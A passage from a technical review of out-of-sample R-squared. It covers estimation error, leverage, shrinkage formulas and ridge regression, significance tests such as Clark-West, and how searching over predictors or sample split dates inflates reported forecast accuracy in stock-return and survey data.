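In the example, the break-even value is 0.12 with even leverage and 0.15 with a D* of 0.75. Ten predictors that explain 10% of the variation would be a respectable finding in much of social science. With 100 people, though, a least-squares model using them would be expected to forecast worse than the average. Tipton proposes working this out before collecting data, much as researchers calculate whether a planned experiment is large enough to detect an effect. The break-even value is a minimal standard, because a study that only just reaches it will beat the average in only about half of samples.

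If the benchmark is instead the average of the 99 people other than the one left out, the error in the intercept cancels. With even leverage the formula then becomes

expected R²_OOS ≈ 1 − (1 − R²_pop) × (n − 1)/(n − p − 1)

which is 0.11 in the example, with a break-even value of p/(n − 1), or 0.10. For one predictor the break-even value is 1/(n − 1), practically the same as Guo and Wachter's 1/t. Two derivations with quite different assumptions, one for stock returns over time and one for people in a survey, therefore agree once the benchmarks match.

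Skewed predictors are the most common cause of a low D*. For 100 people and 10 predictors, Tipton found that skew lowered D* to 0.75 on average and raised the highest leverage from 0.11 to 0.68. Correlation among normally distributed predictors barely lowered D* (0.98), but correlation combined with skew lowered it to 0.55. A categorical predictor that splits people 90/5/5 gave a D* of 0.95, and a 96/2/2 split gave 0.84. If a category has only one member, leave-one-out forecasting fails for that person because the remaining data include no one in the category.

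Extreme values have a similar effect in time series. One of Guo and Wachter's 46 predictors is the variance risk premium, which compares the volatility implied by option prices with the volatility of actual returns. Its R²_OOS was −19.51%, far lower than the 1/t rule could explain. They attribute this to unstable early coefficients and one extreme negative value of the predictor. Ruling out negative forecasts raised the score to −1.00%. In a month when the predictor is ten standard deviations from its mean, error in the estimated slope adds 100 times as much to the squared forecast error as it usually does.

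Tipton tested the formulas in 1,920 simulated settings, most with 1,000 data sets each. The samples ranged from 30 to 600 cases, the number of coefficients from a tenth to twice the sample size, and R²_pop from 0.1 to 0.9. Where least squares had at most half as many coefficients as cases, the formula's typical error was 0.029 with 30 cases and 0.001 with 600. The formula became less accurate as the number of coefficients approached the number of cases, with a typical error of 0.056 at nine coefficients for every ten cases. That is still small given that the simulated values went as low as −29.

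### The smartphone data again

These formulas explain why least squares did so badly on the data about phone use and sociability. Least squares has no unique solution when there are more coefficients than people, so Tipton fitted it to subsets of 25, 100 and 600 of the 1,821 measures. She used each subset both raw and after a rank-normal transform, which replaces each value with the normal quantile for its rank.

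| Measures | Form | D* | Break-even R-squared | Estimated R²_pop | R²_OOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Raw | 0.70 | 0.061 | 0.058 | −0.009 |
| 25 | Transformed | 0.98 | 0.044 | 0.059 | 0.017 |
| 100 | Raw | 0.35 | 0.361 | 0.134 | −0.171 |
| 100 | Transformed | 0.96 | 0.170 | 0.173 | 0.004 |
| 600 | Raw | 0.18 | 0.994 | 0.048 | −155 |
| 600 | Transformed | 0.72 | 0.978 | 0 or less | −42 |

With 100 raw measures, the predictors would have had to explain 36% of the variation in sociability for least squares to predict as well as guessing the average. The 95% interval for the share they do explain has an upper limit of 20%. Researchers can calculate this 36% threshold before seeing any personality scores. With 600 measures, the threshold is 99%, and the model's squared errors were 156 times as large as those from guessing the average.

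Part of the problem comes from a routine step in preparing the data, which was to fill in missing values with the median. For 219 of the 1,821 measures, more than 90% of the participants had no value. After the filling, nearly all participants had the same number on such a measure, and the few with real values far from it had very high leverage. Most of the other measures were also heavily skewed. Transforming the measures had no drawback and lowered the break-even value for 100 measures from 0.361 to 0.170.

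The realised R²_OOS of −0.171 is higher than the formula's expected value, which is about −0.36 with an R²_pop of 0.134 and −0.25 even at the top of the interval. The likely reason is that one participant had a leverage of 0.993, which accounts for about 40% of the estimation error in the formula. When so much depends on the forecast for one person, the score from a single data set can be far from its expected value. Tipton does not treat this comparison as a test of the formula, because the estimate of R²_pop and the R²_OOS come from the same residuals.

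### The older shrinkage formulas

Psychologists worked on this problem long before cross-validation was easy to compute. They wanted to know how well a regression fitted to one group of applicants or pupils would predict for the next, and they looked for formulas that would shrink the in-sample R-squared (R²_in) to the right value. The formulas are easy to confuse because they estimate different quantities. The table applies four of them to 100 people, 10 predictors and an R²_in of 0.281, about the value expected when R²_pop is 0.20.

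| Formula | What it estimates | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wherry | Population R-squared | 1 − (1 − R²_in)(n − 1)/(n − p − 1) | 0.20 |
| Lord–Nicholson | R²_OOS on new outcomes at the same predictor values | As Wherry, with the subtracted term multiplied by (n + p + 1)/n | 0.11 |
| Stein | R²_OOS on new cases with normally distributed predictors | As Wherry, with the subtracted term multiplied by (n − 2)(n + 1)/((n − p − 2)n) | 0.10 |
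| Browne | Squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes in new cases | ((n − p − 3)R⁴_pop + R²_pop)/((n − 2p − 2)R²_pop + p) | 0.14 |

The adjusted R-squared that statistical software prints is Wherry's formula of 1931. It removes the in-sample advantage but ignores the errors in the coefficients, so it estimates how accurate forecasts would be if the true relation were known. Estimating the accuracy of the fitted equation requires a second reduction of similar size. In this example, the first reduction lowers R-squared from 0.28 to 0.20, and the second lowers it to about 0.11.

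In *Estimation of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient* (1988), Kennedy complained that researchers commonly stopped after the first step and used Wherry's formula to judge how well a fitted equation would predict. This overstates the equation's predictive accuracy, by a factor of nearly two in the example.

The names attached to the formulas are not very reliable. In 1979 Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker reported in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient* that the formulas credited to Lord (1950) and Stein (1960) do not appear in the papers cited for them. As far as they could tell, Herzberg published both first, in 1969. Tipton groups Lord, Nicholson, Stein and Browne as having studied how well a fitted equation predicts new cases from the population. However, the formula now named after Lord treats the predictor values as fixed.

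Drasgow and colleagues tested how well the formulas estimate the squared correlation, using simulated samples of 30 to 240 people, with 4 to 12 predictors and population R-squareds from 0 to 0.45. Browne's formula was almost unbiased. The formulas credited to Lord and Stein gave estimates that were too low, especially in small samples with weak predictors. Drasgow and colleagues attribute this bias to a mistaken assumption that forecasts are uncorrelated with their own errors, which is the same as assuming a calibration slope of 1. Overfitted forecasts have a slope below 1, so this result is no reason to prefer Browne's formula for estimating R²_OOS.

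Kennedy's own simulations covered a common situation that none of the four formulas allows for, in which researchers use the data to choose the predictors. A standard procedure picked the best five, six or seven of nine candidates in samples of 30, 70 or 150 people. The formula credited to Stein came closest to the squared correlation in 12 of the 18 experiments, and Wherry's was the most biased in nearly all of them. Stein's formula may have done well partly by luck. It normally gives values below the squared correlation, but searching through the candidates also lowers the true accuracy, so the two effects would tend to offset each other.

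The simulations by Drasgow and colleagues also show how much accuracy a researcher loses by setting data aside for testing. With 12 predictors and a population R-squared of 0.45, an equation fitted to 60 people had an average squared correlation of 0.353 with outcomes in the population. Fitting the equation to 30 of the 60 and testing it on the other 30 gave only 0.260, because 30 people are too few to estimate 12 slopes well. *Essays on Expected Prediction Error*, a thesis on forecasting in finance and economics, finds that holding out more data increases the bias against flexible models. A simple model can therefore predict the held-out data better and still be the worse choice for someone who will fit the final model to all the data.

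### Shrinking the coefficients

Least-squares coefficients are right on average over many training samples, so all of their estimation error is variance. Accepting some bias can reduce the total error. Suppose a forecaster multiplies an estimated slope by a number c between 0 and 1. The forecasts then miss part of the true signal, which adds a squared error proportional to (1 − c)², but the estimation variance falls to c² times its old value. At c = 0.9, shrinking the slope removes 19% of the estimation variance and adds a squared error equal to 1% of the signal's variance.

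For one predictor, Guo and Wachter derive the best c in a simplified case where the true means are zero and the forecaster knows it:

c = S/(S + 1/t)

S, the variance of the signal divided by the variance of the noise, is nearly equal to R²_pop for weak predictors. With an S of 0.14% and 240 months of data, the best c is 0.25, so the forecaster should use only a quarter of the estimated slope. This raises the expected R²_OOS against a forecast of zero from −0.28% to +0.04%. The expected value is never negative with the best c, but a forecaster with 240 months of data doesn't know how strong the signal is and so can't determine the best c.

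Ridge regression applies the same idea to many coefficients at once. It chooses the coefficients that minimize

(sum of squared errors) + κ × (sum of squared slopes)

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has most effect on the combinations of predictors about which the training sample has least to say. If the true slopes are many small effects of similar size, Tipton shows that the best penalty is κ = p(1 − R²_pop)/R²_pop, which is 40 in the example with 100 people and 10 predictors. Ridge then has about as much variance as a least-squares model with seven predictors. With uncorrelated predictors and even leverage, Tipton's formulas put its expected R²_OOS at 0.12, against 0.09 for least squares. The break-even R-squared falls from 0.12 to about 0.06.

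Ridge helps much more when least squares performs badly. With the 100 raw phone measures, ridge needed a population R-squared of only 0.025 to break even, against 0.361 for least squares, and its realised R²_OOS was 0.079 instead of −0.171. It also dealt with the uneven leverage, raising D* from 0.35 to 0.97. Transforming the measures raised ridge's R²_OOS further, to 0.117, probably because the transformed measures are more closely related to sociability; their estimated R²_pop was also higher, at 0.173 instead of 0.134.

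In Tipton's simulations, the ridge formula was accurate even with twice as many coefficients as cases, but its estimates were about 0.04 too high when the true slopes violated the assumption behind the penalty. Whether ridge is the right kind of shrinkage depends on how the signal is distributed. The lasso, which sets many slopes to exactly zero, scored 0.16 higher than the ridge formula when a single predictor carried the whole signal and 0.05 lower when the signal was spread over all the predictors.

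Another way to avoid the variance is to take the slope from theory instead of estimating it. Guo and Wachter tried this for eight stock market predictors, including dividend yields and measures based on option prices, for which financial models imply a particular coefficient. Five of the eight had a negative R²_OOS with estimated coefficients, but all eight had a positive one, between 0.24% and 1.19%, with the theoretical coefficients. The predictor that did best with an estimated coefficient fell from 4.72% to at most 1.19%.

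## How uncertain is a single value, and how is it tested against zero?

With weak predictors, the noise in a single R²_OOS can exceed the predictability itself. A short calculation gives the approximate size of the noise.

### The standard error of a weak forecast

Let y be the outcome, b the benchmark forecast and g the amount by which the model's forecast differs from the benchmark. The model's gain on one case, meaning the benchmark's squared error minus its own, is then

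(y − b)² − (y − b − g)² = 2g(y − b) − g²

R²_OOS is the average gain divided by the benchmark's MSE. Let σ² be the variance of the outcome and v the variance of g as a share of σ². For a weak forecast v is small, so g² hardly varies compared with the first term, and the first term has a variance of about 4 × vσ² × σ². Averaging over m independent cases and dividing by σ² gives

standard error of R²_OOS ≈ 2√(v/m)

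With v = 1% and m = 420 months (35 years), the standard error is 0.98 percentage points. Even a forecaster who knew the true relation, with a population R-squared of 1%, would get a negative R²_OOS in about 15% of such samples. Each forecast's MSE is much less certain, with a standard error of about 7% of its value if outcomes are normally distributed. The ratio of the two MSEs is more precise because a turbulent month raises both by nearly the same amount.

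Dividing that forecaster's expected score, v, by its standard error gives an expected test statistic of √(vm)/2. To reach 1.645, the usual threshold for a one-sided test at the 5% level, m has to be about 10.8/v, which is 1,080 months, or 90 years, at v = 1%. Even then, the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the predictability. An 80% chance takes about 2,470 months. At the 0.14% that Guo and Wachter estimate for the average stock market predictor, even a 50% chance takes more than 640 years.

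The approximation assumes that the gains in different months are independent and that outcomes are no more volatile when the forecasts are far from the benchmark. Returns often violate the second assumption, and the true standard error is then larger. The approximation also treats the forecasts as fixed, so it leaves out the variation from fitting the model to a different training sample.

The formula contains only the spread of the forecasts, so a good forecast and a useless one with the same v have equally noisy scores. They differ in their expected scores:

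expected R²_OOS ≈ (2C − 1)v

where C is the calibration slope. With the sample values of C and v, this is exact for the four sets of forecasts compared earlier.

### Standard errors for cross-validated values

Cross-validation needs a different standard error because each observation is used both to fit models and to score them. This makes the errors correlated, so the usual formula, which assumes independence, gives too small a value. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani use nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside each set of training folds to measure how far such estimates typically are from the true error. They estimate the uncertainty in the method's average error over training samples of that size.

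Hawinkel and colleagues turn this into a standard error for R²_OOS. Let A be the model's cross-validated MSE, B the benchmark's MSE, and ρ the correlation between the two estimates. Then

SE(R²_OOS)² ≈ [SE(A)² + (A/B)² × SE(B)² − 2(A/B) × ρ × SE(A) × SE(B)] / B²

SE(A) comes from the nested cross-validation, and SE(B)² is 2B²/(n − 1). No formula exists for ρ, so they estimate it by resampling the data or by leaving out one observation at a time. In their simulations, ρ was close to 1 when the predictors were useless, and the last term then cancels most of the first two. As the signal became stronger, ρ fell, sometimes below zero. It can be negative because a sample with widely varying predictors has more variable outcomes, which raises B, and gives better coefficients, which lowers A.

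The formula was tested on simulated data with known true values. One set had a single predictor and 20 to 100 observations. The other had 1,000 predictors, at most ten of them informative, and 30 to 100 observations, with a penalised regression as the model. The formula's standard errors tended to be somewhat too large, especially for weak signals, and in most cases the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time or more. A simpler alternative uses the spread of R²_OOS across resampled data sets as the standard error, but this was often too small when the signal was strong. With 1,000 predictors, it also led to too many false findings of a positive R²_OOS.

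Their crop data show how wide the intervals can be. They predicted five traits of 62 rapeseed plants and five traits of 60 maize plants from the activity of 5,000 genes.

| Trait | R²_OOS | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapeseed leaf width | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.58 to 0.86 |
| Rapeseed number of seeds | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.82 |
| Rapeseed number of leaves | 0.19 | 0.25 | −0.30 to 0.67 |
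| Maize leaf-blade width | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.07 to 0.90 |
| Maize husk-leaf length | 0.30 | 0.29 | −0.27 to 0.87 |

Only three of the ten traits had an R²_OOS significantly above zero. Even the difference between 0.72 for leaf width and 0.42 for seeds was not significant (p = 0.11), so ranking the traits by predictability would be mostly guesswork below first place. To compare two models of the same trait, Hawinkel and colleagues recommend testing the difference in MSE, which avoids the uncertainty of a ratio.

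### Two null hypotheses

A test of whether R²_OOS is significantly above zero can use either of two null hypotheses. The first is that the predictors have no value in the population, so their true coefficients are all zero. In that case, estimation error makes the expected R²_OOS negative. The second is that the fitted forecasts are, on average, exactly as accurate as the benchmark. The expected R²_OOS is then zero, which means the population R-squared is at its break-even value.

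The calibration slope distinguishes predictability from accuracy relative to the benchmark. Useless predictors give forecasts with an expected slope of 0 and an expected R²_OOS of −v. Forecasts as accurate as the benchmark have a slope of 0.5. A fitted model with a true slope of 0.3 is therefore evidence of predictability, even though its forecasts are less accurate than the benchmark.

A permutation test, common in biology, addresses the first null. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases and refits the model many times to see what scores arise by chance. Hawinkel and colleagues point out that these scores centre on an unknown value below zero. Their own test, which divides R²_OOS by its standard error, addresses the second null. A score of −0.01 could therefore pass a permutation test but cannot pass theirs.

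Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, draw this distinction for forecasts over time. In their simplest example, one model always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last n outcomes. The first null is that the true mean μ is zero. The second is that μ² = σ²/n, which is also the condition under which the historical mean and zero are equally good benchmarks. For an expanding window, they derive the signal at which two models are equally accurate over the whole evaluation period. With one extra predictor, an initial training sample of 240 months and 760 monthly forecasts, that signal is a population R-squared of about 0.19%, which matches the average shortfall calculated earlier from the 1/t rule.

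### Why the obvious test fails

In 1995 Diebold and Mariano proposed the test that is still standard for comparing two forecasts. It takes the difference between the forecasts' squared errors in each period, averages the differences, and divides by the standard error of the average. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the result should behave like a draw from a standard normal distribution.

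When forecasts reach several periods ahead, their outcomes can overlap. Yearly forecasts made every month, for example, share most of their outcomes, so successive differences are correlated and the standard error has to allow for this. *ForeComp* (2026), an R package, includes several versions of the test that differ in how they allow for the correlation and in the distribution they use for the critical values. According to its documentation, these choices jointly determine how the test behaves in small samples, so a paper should state which version it used.

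The more serious problem arises with nested models, where the benchmark is the larger model with some coefficients set to zero. Most studies of return predictability use nested models, because they compare a regression on one predictor with the historical mean. If the predictor is useless, its estimated coefficient approaches zero as the training sample grows, and the two models' errors become identical. The average difference and its standard error then shrink to zero at the same rate, and Clark and McCracken explain that the ratio of the two does not become normally distributed.

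The approximations above show in which direction it goes wrong. With p useless predictors, v is roughly p/n, so the expected test statistic is

−v / (2√(v/m)) ≈ −½ × √(pm/n)

For one predictor and an evaluation sample four times as long as the training sample, that is −1. It becomes more negative with more forecasts, because they measure the cost of estimation error more precisely. A one-sided test that treats the statistic as standard normal will therefore almost never reject the first null by mistake, but will also miss many predictors that work.

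Clark and McCracken derived the correct distribution in 2001 for a related test, and McCracken did so in 2007 for tests of equal MSE. For forecasts one period ahead with noise of constant variance, the critical values depend on the ratio of m to n, the number of extra predictors and whether the window expands or rolls. McCracken also proposed a statistic that does without the standard error:

m × (benchmark MSE − model MSE) / model MSE = m × R²_OOS / (1 − R²_OOS)

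It directly tests R²_OOS against the first null, with critical values that allow for the expected shortfall. When the noise varies in size or the forecasts reach further ahead, the critical values generally depend on the data as well, and researchers have to simulate them.

*Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (2025) follows tests that Pitarakis published in 2023 and averages the two models' squared errors over different, partly overlapping stretches of the evaluation sample. The difference between the two averages then has a positive variance even if the models are identical, so ordinary critical values apply again. The test probably loses some power, because noise common to both models cancels only where the stretches overlap.

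### The Clark–West adjustment

The most widely used solution is simpler. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, start from the same breakdown of the gain into 2g(y − b) and −g². If the predictors are useless, the first term should average about zero, so the second accounts for the larger model's disadvantage. They add it back:

adjusted gain = (y − b)² − [(y − f)² − (f − b)²]

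where f is the larger model's forecast. The test statistic is the average adjusted gain divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.282 counts as significant at the 10% level, or above 1.645 at the 5% level. The test is one-sided because only a positive average is evidence for the larger model.

The adjusted gain equals 2g(y − b), so the test in effect checks whether the benchmark's errors tend to have the same sign as the model's departures from the benchmark. The average adjusted gain is positive whenever the calibration slope is above 0, whereas a positive R²_OOS requires a slope above 0.5.

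The adjusted statistic is not exactly normal either. Clark and West justify using normal critical values with 400 combinations of sample ratio and number of extra predictors for which Clark and McCracken had computed the true distribution. The normal critical value for a 10% test, 1.282, lay between the 90th and 95th percentiles in all 400 combinations with an expanding window and in 396 with a rolling window. A nominal 10% test should therefore have a true error rate between 5% and 10%, though Clark and West acknowledge that they have no proof of this.

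Their simulations, which measured how often a nominal 10% test gave a false positive, support this. They covered 48 settings modelled on monthly stock returns and quarterly growth, each with 5,000 simulated histories and extra predictors that had no predictive power.

| Test | Median rate of false positives |
|---|---|
| Unadjusted difference in MSE, normal critical values | 0.8% |
| Clark–West, normal critical values | 8.0% |
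| Clark–West, bootstrap critical values | 9.6% |

In one of these settings, with 120 training months and 720 forecasts, the useless predictor raised the MSE by 0.24 from a base of 18, which gives an R²_OOS of about −1.3%. After the adjustment, the average gain was 0.01.

The adjustment matters as much when the predictor is genuine. With 120 training months and 360 forecasts of simulated stock returns, the unadjusted test detected the predictor in 3% of samples and the Clark–West test in 19%. Clark and West put the predictor's R-squared at about 5%, but the coefficients they list imply only 0.17%. The lower figure fits the low detection rates much better, since a predictor with an R-squared of 5% would be easy to detect with 360 forecasts.

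### A significant test with a negative score

Dividing the adjusted gain by the approximate standard error gives

Clark–West statistic ≈ (R²_OOS + v) / (2√(v/m))

so a result is significant at the 5% level whenever R²_OOS exceeds 3.29√(v/m) − v. With 1,000 forecasts and v = 2%, that threshold is −0.53%. The model can lose to the benchmark and still pass.

Clark and West found this in real data when they forecast the growth of American GDP from 1985 to 2004. The benchmark used only the previous quarter's growth, and the larger model added an index of economic activity from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. With a rolling window of 67 quarters, the larger model's MSE was 3.93 and the benchmark's 3.89, an R²_OOS of −1.0%. But the average squared difference between the two forecasts was around 1, so after the adjustment the larger model was ahead by about a quarter. The test statistic was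 2.07. (The approximation gives about 2.2, which is close considering that these forecasts are not weak.)

The index almost certainly contains information about future growth, but forecasts from that rolling regression would have been slightly more accurate without the index. With an expanding window, which uses more data, R²_OOS was 3.4% and the test statistic was again 2.07.

For stock returns, the adjustment did not change the conclusion. Forecasts from the dividend-price ratio had an R²_OOS of −3.4% with a rolling 120-month window and −1.2% with an expanding window. The test statistics were 0.04 and 1.17, respectively. The expanding-window statistic is just below 1.282 but above the exact 10% critical value, which is slightly lower.

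*Return Predictability or Risk Timing?* (Atluri, 2026) questions whether the normal critical values are reliable for a century of stock returns. The term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, had an R²_OOS of −0.52% and a Clark–West statistic of 2.085, which gives a p-value of 0.019 under the normal distribution. A bootstrap that resampled blocks of consecutive months raised the 5% critical value from 1.645 to 5.21 and the p-value to 0.557.

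That gap is startling, given that switching to bootstrap critical values made little difference in Clark and West's simulations, some of which included changing volatility. Resampling the data without first removing any predictability they contain would also produce a p-value near one half, because the resampled statistics would centre on the original statistic instead of on zero. Unless the bootstrap imposed the null hypothesis, we can learn little about the Clark–West test from its result.

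### Testing the fitted forecasts

A forecaster choosing between two fitted models needs a test of the second null. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, trace the available methods to two frameworks, those of West (1996) and Giacomini and White (2006). In Giacomini and White's framework, the researcher refits the model on a rolling window whose length stays fixed as the number of forecasts grows. The coefficient estimates therefore never converge, so nested models never become identical, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is approximately normal again. The statistic then tests whether the method, including its window length and estimation error, forecasts as well as the benchmark.

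The approach does not cover expanding windows, which most studies of stock returns use. Clark and McCracken (2012) developed a bootstrap for these. It first scales the coefficients of the extra predictors so that the two models would be equally accurate over the evaluation period. It then generates many artificial series of outcomes from the larger model with these scaled coefficients, keeping the real predictor values, and computes the test statistic on each. The actual statistic is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of the statistics from the artificial series. Clark and McCracken prove that the method works for one extra predictor, or for several if the forecasts are for the next period and the noise has constant variance.

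Giacomini and White also proposed a stricter, conditional null: nothing known when the forecasts are made should help to predict which of them will turn out more accurate. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that this can't be true of fitted models. If the forecasts are f₁ and f₂, the difference in their squared errors is

(y − f₁)² − (y − f₂)² = (f₂ − f₁)(2y − f₁ − f₂)

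Given what is known at the time, the expected difference between the two forecasts' squared errors is zero only if the expected outcome is exactly halfway between the forecasts. Suppose a regression forecasts a return of 1.0% and the historical mean is 0.6%. The true expected return would have to be 0.8%, and it would have to change whenever estimation errors changed either forecast, which does not happen in any ordinary data-generating process.

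Researchers can still use the test for the unconditional null that the two forecasts are equally accurate on average, but the simple form of its standard error is then a problem because it assumes that successive differences are uncorrelated, and forecasts from overlapping windows share estimation errors. Zhu and Timmermann simulated a comparison between a rolling average and a forecast of zero, with strongly skewed noise. A nominal 5% test on 1,000 forecasts gave the following false-positive rates.

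| Window length | Giacomini–White | Diebold–Mariano, allowing for correlation | Two-block test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 12% | 5% |
| 10 | 19% | 13% | 5% |
| 30 | 10% | 9% | 5% |

The last column shows their preferred alternative, which splits the evaluation sample into blocks, averages the differences within each, and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. The test is accurate but has low power, which the table doesn't show. With two blocks it has one degree of freedom, so a two-sided 5% test needs a t-statistic above 12.7 and will miss most real differences. The simulated windows are also much shorter than the 120 or 240 months common in finance, and the distortion shrinks as the window gets longer. With less skewed noise and a window of 30, the original test gave too few false positives. The objection to the conditional null is convincing, but how badly unconditional tests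 are distorted in practice seems to depend heavily on the data.

### Do out-of-sample tests waste data?

Inoue and Kilian argued in 2004 that many researchers were wrong to conclude that a predictor's success in an in-sample test was spurious when it failed out of sample. They explained that in-sample tests use all the data and are better at finding weak predictors.

Suppose a predictor has a population R-squared of 1%, and a researcher with 660 months of data forecasts the last 420 using a rolling window of 240 months. The expected R²_OOS is about 0.58%, and estimation error raises v to about 1.42%.

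| Test | Expected statistic | Chance of significance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample t-test on all 660 months | 2.6 | 83% |
| Clark–West | 1.7 | 53% |
| Diebold–Mariano | 0.5 | 13% |

The first two tests, the t-test and the Clark–West test, are for whether the predictor has any value. The third is for whether the fitted forecasts beat the average, which is harder to show, so the lower power in the last row is only partly due to a weaker test. The Clark–West test has much less power than the t-test, even though the null is the same, because it has fewer months to score and noisier coefficients.

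Zhu and Timmermann accept that out-of-sample tests can be much weaker than in-sample tests, also citing later work by Hansen and Timmermann. They give three reasons to run them anyway: the tests are less prone to the bias that comes from trying many predictors, they show how a model's performance changes over time, and they show how useful the model would have been in real time. The first advantage is only partial, because a researcher can also try many predictors, or many ways of splitting the sample, to find a good out-of-sample result.

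In 2005, Campbell and Thompson cited low power in objecting to Goyal and Welch's negative findings on stock returns. According to Guo and Wachter, Goyal and Welch replied that nobody should use R²_OOS alone, and that it is a second check for predictors that are already significant in-sample. Guo and Wachter agree. In their simulations with 46 genuine predictors, the average in-sample t-statistic was only 1.34 or 1.67, depending on the design, so most would not have reached the second check.

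The reply is weaker for predictors that reach the second check. A predictor with an expected t-statistic of 2 over the 660 months has a population R-squared of about 0.6%, but with a 240-month rolling window its R²_OOS would still be negative about 42% of the time. A negative R²_OOS is therefore weak evidence that the predictor passed the first check by chance.

Deciding whether to use a predictor from now on does not require splitting the sample. *In-Sample Tests of Predictive Ability* (Clark and McCracken, 2009) tests the second null with an ordinary t-statistic from the full sample. At the break-even R-squared for one predictor, about 1/n, the expected t-statistic is 1 instead of 0. If theory predicts a positive coefficient, the researcher therefore subtracts 1 from the t-statistic before comparing it with the usual critical values. If the sign is unknown, the squared t-statistic must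 exceed 5.217 at the 10% level instead of 2.706. In the 660-month example, the expected statistic after the subtraction is 1.6, which gives a 47% chance of significance at the 5% level.

Clark and McCracken simulated monthly returns for which the two models were equally accurate. Ordinary tests at the 10% level favoured the larger model in 22% to 38% of samples, while the new test, with bootstrap critical values, did so in 8% to 9%. But the new test has low power. When a predictor explained about 0.7% of the variation in returns, enough to improve the forecasts, the test detected the improvement in 13% of 240-month samples and 37% of 600-month samples.

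They then applied it to 16 predictors of American stock returns from 1956 to 2002. For returns one month ahead, seven predictors were significant at the 10% level under the ordinary t-test, but none was under the new test. For returns over twelve months, three were significant under the ordinary test with bootstrap critical values, and only the return on long-term bonds remained significant under the new test. Several of these variables may well be related to future returns, but 47 years of data provided little evidence that a regression on any one of them would forecast next month's return better than the historical mean.

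## What makes an out-of-sample R-squared too high?

Estimation error lowers the expected out-of-sample R-squared, but a published value can also be too high. The benchmark may be too easy to beat, or researchers may have picked the best of many forecasts or accidentally used information from after the forecast date. An upward error of one percentage point makes little difference to a river flow forecast with an R²_OOS of 80%, but it can account for the entire finding in a study of monthly stock returns, where it is about seven times the 0.14% that Guo and Wachter estimate for the average predictor.

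### The best of twenty useless forecasts

Suppose a researcher tries 20 predictors that have nothing to do with stock returns. The forecasts are independent of each other, each has a variance of 1% of the outcome's, and the researcher scores them on 420 months. Each forecast then has an expected R²_OOS of −1%, with a standard error of 0.98 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best forecast should score about

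−1% + 1.87 × 0.98% = +0.8%

In 96% of such studies, at least one of the 20 useless forecasts beats the benchmark. The best of them looks almost as good as a forecast that uses the true relation and has a population R-squared of 1%. Real predictors tend to resemble each other, so the best one gains less from luck. If the 20 scores had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the best would average −0.2%.

The simplest protection is to choose on one set of data and score on another. If the researcher picks the winner on the first 210 months, its score there should be about +1.6%, higher than over the full period because a shorter period is noisier. On the remaining 210 months, its expected score is −1% again. The drawback is that the score on the second half has a standard error of 1.4 points.

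Nested validation does the same within cross-validation. The researcher sets one fold aside, compares the candidates using only the other folds, refits the winner on those folds and scores it on the fold set aside, then repeats this for every fold. The winner may differ from fold to fold, so the score belongs to the whole procedure, including the selection. (The nested cross-validation of Bates and colleagues has a similar structure but a different purpose.)

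Any step that uses the outcomes has to be repeated within each fold, using only the training data. Suppose a biologist has 100 plants and 1,000 useless gene measurements, picks the gene most correlated with the trait across all 100 plants, and only then cross-validates a regression on that gene. Each plant's forecast comes from coefficients fitted without that plant, but the biologist has already used the plant to choose the gene, so the cross-validated R-squared will be a little under 0.1 on average.

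When there is too little data to set any aside, a researcher can use a stricter test of significance. In 2000 the econometrician Halbert White proposed a test called the reality check, which compares the best forecast's average gain with the best that luck would produce from the same set of forecasts. The researcher subtracts each forecast's average gain from its monthly gains, so that every forecast averages zero, then draws blocks of months at random from these adjusted gains, thousands of times, and records the best average in each draw. Using the same months for every forecast preserves the correlation between them.

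In the example with 20 independent forecasts, the best would need an R²_OOS of about 2.7% to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.6% for a single forecast chosen in advance. The forecaster who knows the true relation and has a population R-squared of 1% would reach 2.7% in only about 4% of samples.

White's method treats every forecast as if it were as good as the benchmark, so adding poor forecasts raises the threshold for the good ones. Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem in two ways. It divides each average gain by its standard error, and it leaves clearly bad forecasts with their negative averages, so they rarely have the largest value in the random draws. With 420 months, "clearly bad" means a t-statistic below about −1.9. Neither test covers nested models refitted on an expanding window, and neither can correct for forecasts that the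 researcher tried but left out of the test.

### Choosing the split date and the window

Even with one predictor and one model, a researcher has to decide when the evaluation sample begins. Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, tried every date that left at least 5% of the months on either side, using American stock returns from 1926 to 2010 and 21 predictors (15 standard financial variables and six measures of investor sentiment). The results varied so much that a researcher could find evidence for or against predictability just by moving the date.

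The out-of-sample R-squared inevitably varies somewhat with the split date. A later split gives the first model more training data, and the last possible split leaves only about 51 months for evaluation. Over that many months, the R-squared of a forecast with a variance of 1% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. If a researcher tries several dates and reports the best result, the reported R-squared is likely to be too high.

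Kolev and Karapandza suggest two remedies. One is to plot R²_OOS and its p-value for every split date, so that readers can see whether a result depends on the date chosen. The other is to combine the Clark–West statistics for all the dates by taking their maximum or mean. To see how large this combined statistic gets by chance, they generated 9,999 artificial histories in which the predictor had no predictive power, and repeated the calculation across all split dates in each.

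For eight of the 21 predictors, at least one split date gave a statistic above the usual 5% threshold of 1.645.

| Predictor | Highest statistic | p-value ignoring the search | p-value allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend yield | 2.83 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 2.75 | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| Cross-sectional premium | 2.48 | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 2.46 | 0.007 | 0.061 |
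| Earnings-price ratio | 2.15 | 0.016 | 0.117 |
| Equity share in new issues | 1.97 | 0.025 | 0.093 |
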